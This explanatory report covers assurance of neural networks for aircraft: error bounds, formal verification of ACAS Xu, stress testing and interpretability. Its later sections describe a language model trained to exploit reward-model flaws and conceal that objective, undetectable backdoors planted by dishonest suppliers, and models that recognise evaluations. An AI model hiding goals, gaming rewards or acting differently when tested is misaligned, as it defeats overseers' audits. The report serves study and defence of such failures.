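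The bound also applies only to the version tested. A bug fix usually changes a few lines, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that even so, a bad fix could make the software worse by any amount. Retraining can change every weight in a network. It would be optimistic to count the earlier clean tests toward the new version but not the failure that prompted the retraining. Salako and Muhammad cite a more cautious rule for ordinary software, which is to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior in their example, one failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229.

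### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the data its developers have. EASA expects developers to estimate this gap, and a generalisation bound is one way to do so.

One standard bound works as follows. Suppose the developers choose among M possible networks, and measure error rates on n independent examples from the same conditions as service. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every one of the M networks satisfies

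true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

The proof uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It implies that the chance of a given network's measured error rate being too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the M networks is therefore at most M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

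With a million independent images and δ = 0.05, the margin depends heavily on how much choice the developers had:

| How the developers use the images | M | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate one finished network on images it has never seen | 1 | 0.12 |
| To pick the best of 20 finished networks | 20 | 0.17 |
| To train a network with a million weights of 8 bits each | 2^8,000,000 | 167 |

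The bound in the last line is useless, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. It has to allow for every setting of the weights that training could have produced. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would require about 28 billion independent images. Real networks often do far better on new images than this calculation guarantees, and mathematicians have found tighter bounds that take account of more than the number of possible networks. Even so, measuring a finished network's error rate on fresh data is simpler and usually gives a much better guarantee.

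The guarantee in the first line of the table is useful if the system must be right on 99 per cent of images, but not for the strictest targets. At ten images a second, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and the margin of 0.12 percentage points is some 40 billion times larger. The 3/n bound, which applies when a test finds no errors, is tighter, but a million error-free images still only bound the failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image.

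All of these guarantees also require the images to be representative of those the system will process in service. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis produced the *MLEAP final report* (2024) for EASA's MLEAP project, which had separate tasks on data and on generalisation guarantees. EASA's slides on the project report that developers often don't address whether their data is complete and representative, and that there is a notable lack of tools for assessing either. A calculated guarantee is therefore less valuable than it looks, because even though the formula is exact, developers are poorly equipped to check whether it applies to their data.

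A guarantee can also lapse after certification if conditions change. Cima and colleagues therefore say that guaranteeing performance requires checking during operation that inputs still fit the distribution identified in development.

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), mapped where errors occur in two networks that use a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing drone is from the runway's centre line. One network was good overall but had a small bias on one side of the line. The other did better on that side but was substantially wrong when the drone was far out on the opposite side. A single average for each network would not have shown this difference. Both networks still steered the drone satisfactorily in the complete system, because the controller could tolerate their errors.

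### Average error and concentrated error

An average error rate is evidence that a system is correct if the requirement is itself an average. It is much weaker evidence that the system is free of harmful unintended behaviour, because it doesn't show how large the errors are or when they occur.

Suppose two camera networks each process the 600,000 images from the last minute of 1,000 landings. Each is wrong by nine degrees in 600 images. The first network's errors are spread at random, while the second's all occur in one landing, towards a low sun with a wet camera window. The display ignores one or two odd readings in a row but accepts a third.

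| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Landings with at least one wrong image | about 450 | 1 |
| Frequency of landings with three wrong images in a row | about 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Both networks meet a requirement to be right in 99.9 per cent of images, and the second does better when measured by the number of landings with an error. But the second shows a false attitude for the whole final minute of one landing in 1,000, while the first would almost never mislead the pilots.

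More generally, a network can meet any requirement that tolerates an average error rate of 0.1 per cent and still always be wrong in a condition that makes up 0.1 per cent of operation. If the condition is much rarer than that, random test landings may well miss it, just as random data collection can.

Engineers can do better by counting harmful events in the complete system instead of wrong images. They could treat each landing as one trial, which fails if the display misleads the pilots for more than a second. The 3/n bound then covers harm from any cause, including behaviour nobody anticipated, which helps support a claim of innocuity. But the testers must recognise the harm when it occurs, and each trial takes longer. Each simulated run down the runway took He and Schumann about three minutes. At that speed, one simulator would take 150 hours to show a failure rate below one run in 1,000,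 and 17 years to show one below one in a million.

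## Mathematical proof about neural networks

A proof can cover every input in a region, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Proofs are possible because a frozen neural network is a fixed formula, so questions about its outputs have mathematical answers. Engineers call the search for these answers formal verification.

The engineer writes down a property of this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) meets the condition C

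A program called a solver then searches for an input in X whose output violates C. If it finds one, this counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. The solver may also run out of time without proving or disproving the property.

### Two neurons by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their solver with a network small enough to verify with a pencil. Its two neurons use ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero:

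h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Katz and colleagues' equations give the output y as |x|, which equals the input x only when x isn't negative, though they describe the two as always identical. Suppose the property is that y is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1.

The method that takes the least computation is to calculate the range of each neuron's possible outputs, layer by layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum of the two outputs therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both neurons outputting 1 at once. But h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, and h₂ only at x = −1.

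Splitting into cases removes the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The property holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the solver would have found a counterexample such as x = 1.

Each neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero. Once this is fixed for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and fast methods exist for those. The difficulty is that n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

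Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A method that solved it quickly for every network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of notoriously hard search problems. They proved this by building logic puzzles out of neurons. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Enough of these pieces can be combined into a network that can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

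Real networks usually need fewer splits than the worst case. The solver doesn't need to split on a neuron whose total can't be negative given the ranges, and each split narrows the ranges of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often made it unnecessary to split on the rest. Reluplex also delays splitting by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the mismatch, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

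### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table might have been too large for the memory of certified flight computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A strong turn changes the heading by three degrees per second.

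Earlier certification work on such systems had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the simulated ones. They used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
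| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
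| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 1 each | Both held | 50 and 5.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 hours |

The time a proof takes also depends on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no disturbance of up to 0.01 changed the advisory, and four hours for disturbances of up to 0.1.

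The developers drew different conclusions from the violated properties. The solver found an input, following a weak left turn, on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of this had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But when 35 networks violated the property about the worst score, the developers decided that the property was too strict, because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory. Verification can therefore expose mistakes in the requirements, which helps developers specify what they intend. But excusing a counterexample after the fact is a bad habit unless the safety engineers agree that the behaviour is harmless.

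A proved property can also be less reassuring than it sounds. The property about an intruder approaching from close ahead covers cases where the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun at that moment would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet.

### Adding the aircraft's motion

To find out whether aircraft collide, engineers have to analyse the whole loop. A network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and perhaps a different one of the 45 networks issues the next advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses this loop with backreachability, which starts from states the aircraft must avoid and works backwards to the encounters that lead to them. The paper concludes that the early prototype's networks are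 unsafe.

In one encounter that the study lists second by second, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. The networks keep advising a weak right turn as the distance shrinks from 4,208 to 2,532 feet, and switch to a strong right turn only at 2,306 feet. Two seconds later the aircraft are 1,787 feet apart, closing at about 270 feet per second, and five seconds from losing vertical separation. None of the ten properties applies to this part of the encounter, so every advisory in it could be consistent with all ten.

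Cofer reports a simpler kind of gap in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev examined the network in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (2023), using Marabou, a later solver from much of the Reluplex team. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 metres apart. But the aircraft did not turn away from an intruder approaching at the minimum distance.

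Cofer calls this unintended behaviour. If a requirement demanded the turn, the behaviour was a failure of correctness in Holloway's terms, a kind that solvers are good at finding. Liu and colleagues found it because they had the solver check approaching aircraft at that distance, which it wouldn't have done without being told to.

### Scale and speed in 2026

Researchers compare solvers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the regular track. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding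 counterexamples to the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. One of them, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network to prove the limit on the score for "clear of conflict". Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours on each of the 41 networks where it succeeded. Part of the speedup comes from newer hardware. α,β-CROWN also showed that the property about strong turns, which Reluplex had left unresolved, is false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

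Much of the improvement comes from better bounds. The leading tools bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, and split only where these bounds are too loose. In the two-neuron network, h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2 for x between −1 and 1, and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting.

Solvers can now prove narrow properties of some very large networks. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, which concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. On a set of deliberately hard image problems with much smaller networks, it solved only 38 of 60. The difficulty of a problem depends more on how many neurons could be either active or inactive across the inputs being checked than on the total number of neurons.

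In April 2023 Collins Aerospace and EASA published a joint report on formal methods for learning assurance. Its example is a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft equipment. The competition includes a version of this task, and in 2026 seven tools solved all of the task's 62 problems, proving 45 properties and disproving 17.

### What the list of properties leaves out

Proving that a network has a required property supports correctness more strongly than testing can. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, whereas a proof rules out any failure in the region it covers.

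The proof is evidence of innocuity only for the behaviour that someone thought to check. The property about an intruder approaching from close ahead covers about one part in 40 million of the volume of possible inputs. Together, the four properties that Katz and colleagues checked on most of the networks cover about 0.02 per cent. Volume is a crude measure, since some encounters matter far more than others, but an examiner would still need a reason to believe that the network's behaviour on the remaining inputs is harmless.

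One solution is a complete list of properties, which would have to cover every possible input and rule out every output that could contribute to a failure condition. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes formal methods among the evidence that certification needs, but leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Counting proved properties would not settle this, because a hundred properties about distant intruders are worth less than one that covers the whole region where collisions can happen.

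Another solution is to compare the network with a reference function g that engineers already trust. They would prove that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the operational design domain

If the safety assessment shows that an error of up to ε is harmless, no harmful unintended behaviour can remain inside the domain. This is the strongest support for innocuity that proof can offer, because nobody has to list the possible unintended behaviours.

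The competition includes a set of 60 problems of this form. They divide the inputs of an aircraft taxiing controller into regions, and the tools must determine whether the network stays within a margin of a linear formula in each region. Nine tools solved all 60, proving that the network stays within the margin in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other. However, the researchers had derived the formulas from the network, so the results show that the formulas describe the network well, but not that the formulas or the network are safe.

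A similar comparison for ACAS Xu looks feasible. Dividing each of the five inputs into 20 ranges gives 3.2 million boxes per network, or 144 million for all 45. At two seconds per box, the work would take about nine years on one machine, or just over three days on a thousand. Some boxes would need further splitting. The 2026 competition also included 50 problems called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which presumably compare pairs of networks, though the organisers haven't yet published a description. α,β-CROWN proved 46 and disproved four.

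However, a network whose scores are close to the table's can still give a different advisory. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a score of 10.0 and a weak left turn 10.3, and the network is within 0.2 of both. It could output 10.2 and 10.1, and so advise the turn because its score is lower. Engineers would have to show either that such near-ties don't occur or that both advisories are safe when they do.

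Cofer lists a cruder method for simple networks, which is to round every input to a value in the training data. For ACAS Xu, the network would receive only inputs that appear in the table, so engineers could check all its answers against the table's without a solver. If the table holds 100 million situations, a computer that evaluates 100,000 a second would finish in about 17 minutes. But rounding gives up an advantage of the network, which Katz and colleagues report can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies smoothly between the table's entries. This advantage also makes the table an imperfect reference, since engineers can't require the network to improve on the table and always agree with it.

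Cofer points out that some simple networks replace existing alternatives only to save memory or computing time, and these methods work best on such networks. He thinks their developers may be able to show that the networks have no unintended functions. He suggests allowing them at levels up to A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs and go through a full learning assurance process. He explicitly excludes image inputs.

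### Properties of camera images

The camera network that reports attitude has no trusted reference function, because nobody has adequate rules for finding the horizon. Engineers can't state the main requirement as a property either, because it would have to cover "every image taken at a pitch of five degrees", and nobody can describe that set of images as a condition on pixel values. Nobody can describe the set of images that show a runway that way either. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks but also the hardest kind of function to verify, because the networks are large and usable requirements are lacking.

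Most proofs about neural networks show only that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount δ. Such a proof covers an astronomical number of images, but they all look nearly identical. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the network mistakes a bank of cloud for the horizon, a solver may prove that it makes the same mistake however the pixels vary within δ.

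Even this narrow guarantee is hard to obtain. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained to make such proofs easier classified 57 per cent of a set of small pictures correctly. A solver could prove for only 35 per cent of the set that the correct answer would stay the same when each pixel changed by up to 8/255 of its range. For a smaller change of up to 2/255, the figures for another network were 84 and 66 per cent. Both networks fall far short of what an aircraft system needs if it must be right in 99.9 per cent of images.

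Another approach describes changes in the scene instead of in the pixels. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves towards an object or turns. This is closer to what happens in an aircraft, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about a four-thousandth of a degree.

An image generator lets a proof cover much larger changes to an image. The taxiing controller in the competition works from camera images. Researchers joined it to a second network that draws a picture of the taxiway from four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that stand for variations in the surroundings. A solver can then cover every position and heading in a region. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator's training images contained no wet taxiways, the proof probably doesn't apply to a wet taxiway,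 so the engineers still have to ask whether their data are complete.

### Rounding and wrong verdicts

A proof applies to the formula the solver analysed, which may differ from what the aircraft's computer calculates. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Reordered as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the calculation gives 1. Two computers that add up a node's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same weights.

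Solvers also round numbers. Reluplex does so because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects its calculations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a sound result. PyRAT's developers designed it to remain sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

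The gap has caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat a rival's proof as wrong. They admit that the verdict in these borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

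For certification, engineers can leave a margin for rounding error. If the output must not exceed 1, they might prove that the exact formula never exceeds 0.99 and show separately that rounding on the flight computer changes the output by less than 0.01. They also need to verify the converted network, because a proof about the original weights doesn't automatically apply to it.

The solver may also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and Vibecheck none, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A false counterexample does little harm because the engineer can check it by running the network, but a false proof is much harder to notice.

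In one set of 200 problems about image networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs may be genuine, but a tool that answered "proved" every time would have scored just as well. The organisers' long-term goal is to require solvers to output proofs. An examiner could then trust a small program that checks each proof instead of the much larger program that found it.

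## Searching for behaviour that nobody specified

A solver can find counterexamples only to properties that somebody has written down. Engineers can also search for harmful behaviour directly. They still have to define harm, for example as an aircraft leaving the runway, but they don't have to guess what the network will do to cause it. This kind of search suits checking for innocuity, because nobody can list everything a network might have learned, but the safety assessment already lists the failure conditions.

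*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) warns that training may introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace*, list how to mitigate such behaviour as an open research question.

### The likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. If the search ignored likelihood, it could always cause a crash in a driving simulator by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, which would show little about the system under test.

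The search program controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres. It doesn't need to know how the tested system works. It learns by trial and reward, with a score like this:

- Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, which is more negative for unlikely disturbances.
- A run that ends in failure receives no further penalty.
- A run that ends without failure receives a large penalty, which grows with its distance from failure.

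Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the best score. Two gusts with a probability of 0.1 each incur a total penalty of 4.6 points, while a single gust with a probability of 0.001 incurs 6.9, so the two gusts score better. The distance term lets the program learn from near misses.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Failure meant two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found such a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These are not collision rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the program then steered the pilots towards it.

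In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system told all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this flaw, but the search found it without being given a description of it.

The same method can compare a new system with an old one. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. They kept the ten best paths from each, and 28 of these 27,000 paths contained such a failure. This comparison is useful when a learned component replaces a conventional one, because the old system serves as a reference even where the requirements have gaps.

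### A taxiing controller that passed its tests

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a small network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway. Once a second, the network receives an image from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. In 400 ordinary simulations with varied clouds and starting positions, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre after 20 seconds.

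The researchers then searched for image disturbances that would push it more than ten metres off course. The search program chose only the size and direction of each disturbance, because choosing 128 pixel changes at every step would have made the search enormous. The solver Marabou then worked out which pixel changes of that size would alter the steering most. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and at each step the program could choose the strongest push to the left or the strongest push to the right.

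| Largest change to any pixel | Result | Log-likelihood of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | Off the taxiway in 26 steps | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | Off in 21 steps | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | Off in 11 steps | −98.1 |

At 0.035, pushing constantly in one direction wasn't enough to force the aircraft off the taxiway, but the program found that it could do so by turning the aircraft slightly right, then sharply left. The network was easiest to mislead while the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. The researchers checked this by replaying the disturbances from different starting points. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed in a gap and stayed on otherwise.

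No requirement mentioned the gaps, and the weakness had not appeared in 400 good runs. Engineers can now train the network on more images of gaps, or assess what happens there. Which failure is most likely depends on the model of disturbances. Julian and colleagues assumed that small pixel changes are more likely than large ones, regardless of their pattern, but a solver's worst pattern is much rarer than random noise of the same size. When they replaced the solver with the worst of 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft stayed within five metres of the centre even at 0.035. The experiment therefore identifies a weakness but doesn't show how often it would matter in service. Skid marks and puddles, which the researchers left for later work, would be more realistic disturbances.

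*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a similar search by a team at Berkeley. Boeing supplied a taxiing network without describing its training images, which made the search fairer because the team couldn't aim at known gaps. The team varied six features of the simulated scene, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation, and found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway.

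### Conditions that the data never covered

Späth and Daw (2024) analyse points in the operational design domain that the data never covered. These points deserve attention because the network has been neither trained nor tested on them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites the method as a way to detect unintended behaviour before deployment.

Suppose the camera network's data include steep banks and low sun, but never both at once. Engineers have no labelled image of that combination, so they cannot calculate the network's error on it. They could generate images in a simulator, where the true pitch is known, and pass any large errors to the safety assessment. But if the simulated glare is unrealistic, they may find errors that wouldn't happen in flight, or miss some that would.

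The first step is to find the conditions that testing has not covered. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the operational design domain (ODD) into cells, removes those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and lists the cells that no executed scenario reached. The paper tries this on a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using 1.97 million records from earlier work. Each cell covers a 30-foot band of relative altitude and a one-second band of time to closest approach. Many cells can be removed because aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide with only a few seconds left. Such reasoning removed about 60 per cent of the space.

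A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point. Stefani and colleagues warn that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, because a test may reach a faulty region without triggering the fault. The list also can't show gaps in parameters nobody included, such as cloud shape.

Training runs can miss quite ordinary situations. When He and Schumann plotted the runs for their taxiing drone, they found that all started near the beginning of the runway and continued normally, so none covered an aircraft entering halfway along. Their search concentrates simulated runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where small changes in conditions matter most.

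### Rules from inside the network

Researchers who examine a network's internals are trying to give unwanted behaviour a location, as it usually has in ordinary code.

The Prophecy tool, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), extracts rules from a trained network. Brat, Ellis and Brandt, in *AI/ML Assurance*, a NASA presentation, give their form:

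for every input x, if σ(x) holds, then P(F(x)) holds

Here σ is a pattern of active and inactive neurons, F(x) is the network's output and P is a property of that output. In the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the rule "if h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, the output equals the input" covers every positive input.

For a larger network, Prophecy runs many inputs and records which neurons are active and whether the output has a given property. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which neurons are active, to predict whether the output has the property. Each branch that leads to a consistent answer suggests a rule. A solver can try to prove that the rule holds for all inputs, but without a proof it remains a statistical pattern.

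For the camera network, one rule might be that the reported pitch is below five degrees whenever neurons 4 and 17 are active and neuron 9 is not. A solver might prove this rule, but it could not prove that the aircraft's true pitch is below five degrees. Engineers can instead look for patterns of neuron activity that accompany wrong answers on labelled images. If the images with one such pattern all contain a sloping bank of cloud, the safety assessment can consider sloping cloud as a hazard rather than treating the errors as unrelated.

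Cofer adds that inputs unlike the training data may produce novel activations that lead to dangerous outputs. But flagging every new combination of active neurons would raise too many false alarms, because harmless new images often produce new combinations as well.

Examining a network's internals is most useful for suggesting experiments. If neurons that respond to airport buildings strongly influence the reported pitch, engineers can paint the buildings out of the images and see whether the reported pitch changes. If it does, they have found a fault. Finding no such neurons tells them much less, because the network may represent the buildings in a way they didn't recognise. Interpretability can therefore justify rejecting a network or restricting its use, but it can't yet show that nothing harmful remains.

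### An audit for a planted objective

One way to test a search is to plant something and see whether people find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on them. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited others described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, beyond the specific behaviours it was trained to show. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

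Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable topics, so an auditor can see which are active during a suspicious answer and look up other text that activates them.

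The result supports giving examiners more than the ability to query a finished product. It doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the fourth team had neither. The training data were also unusually helpful because they described the supposed flaws in plain English, whereas the images used to train a camera network don't explain what it will learn.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the audit in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. They gave the same model to an AI investigator, which identified the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Their AI investigator did best with tools that only query the model, although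 tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those taught by demonstrations.

### What a clean search is worth

Lee and colleagues write that when adaptive stress testing finds no failure, it remains uncertain whether none exists or the search missed one. The statistical bounds for random tests don't apply, because the search doesn't draw its test cases at random from the conditions the system meets in service.

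Planted faults supply the missing number. Let P be the probability, before the search, that a harmful behaviour exists, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

If P is 30 per cent, the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that the search finds the behaviour | Probability that it exists after a clean search |
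|---|---|
| 13% (one automated audit) | 27% |
| 42% (combined automated audits) | 20% |
| 86% | 6% |

The first two rows use the success rates of the automated audits. To justify the third at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to plant 20 independent faults and find all of them, since a method that detects 86 per cent of faults has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

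The planted faults must also resemble the real ones. A manufacturer could train versions of the camera network on late labels, or on images where one airport's buildings always accompany a climb, and ask a separate team to find the fault. Success would support a claim about that kind of fault, but it would provide little evidence about kinds that nobody thought of planting, and ruling those out is the hardest part of innocuity to support.

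### Behaviour that testing cannot find

Some planted behaviour cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for somebody else. A backdoor is a hidden way for the supplier to get the answer they choose from the classifier by slightly changing the input.

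"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an efficient tester who can only query it has at most a negligible chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the original. A tester is "efficient" if their method's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Most cryptographers believe that secure digital signatures exist, and everyday internet security depends on them.

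For certain simple kinds of network, a stronger result holds under a different cryptographic assumption. Even an examiner with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. The backdoored network can look robust even though every input can be slightly altered so that the network gets it wrong. Therefore, no efficient method can certify all the honest robust networks of this kind while rejecting all the backdoored ones.

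The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, in which cryptography hides the flaw. Ordinary searches may well find an accidental error, such as a network mistaking cloud for the horizon. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a good enough test procedure will reveal whatever a network contains. Controlling who trains the network, and on what data, gives protection against a dishonest supplier that testing can't provide.

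A later reply shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the right answers, which the supplier doesn't control. In a simplified case, suppose the true function g is linear, so that

g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the suspect network about x, where the backdoor may be active, the user picks r at random and asks about x + r and r. If each of these looks like a random input and the network is wrong on 1 per cent of such inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Taking the median of five independent attempts reduces this to less than 0.01 per cent. The attacker can't prepare for inputs that the user chooses at random.

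The defence works for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and for some others with suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows of such a structure in the relation between a photograph and an aircraft's pitch. Adding two photographs of the horizon, for example, doesn't produce one that shows the sum of their pitches.

### Models that recognise tests

A further difficulty is that advanced general-purpose models can notice signs that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 per cent of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

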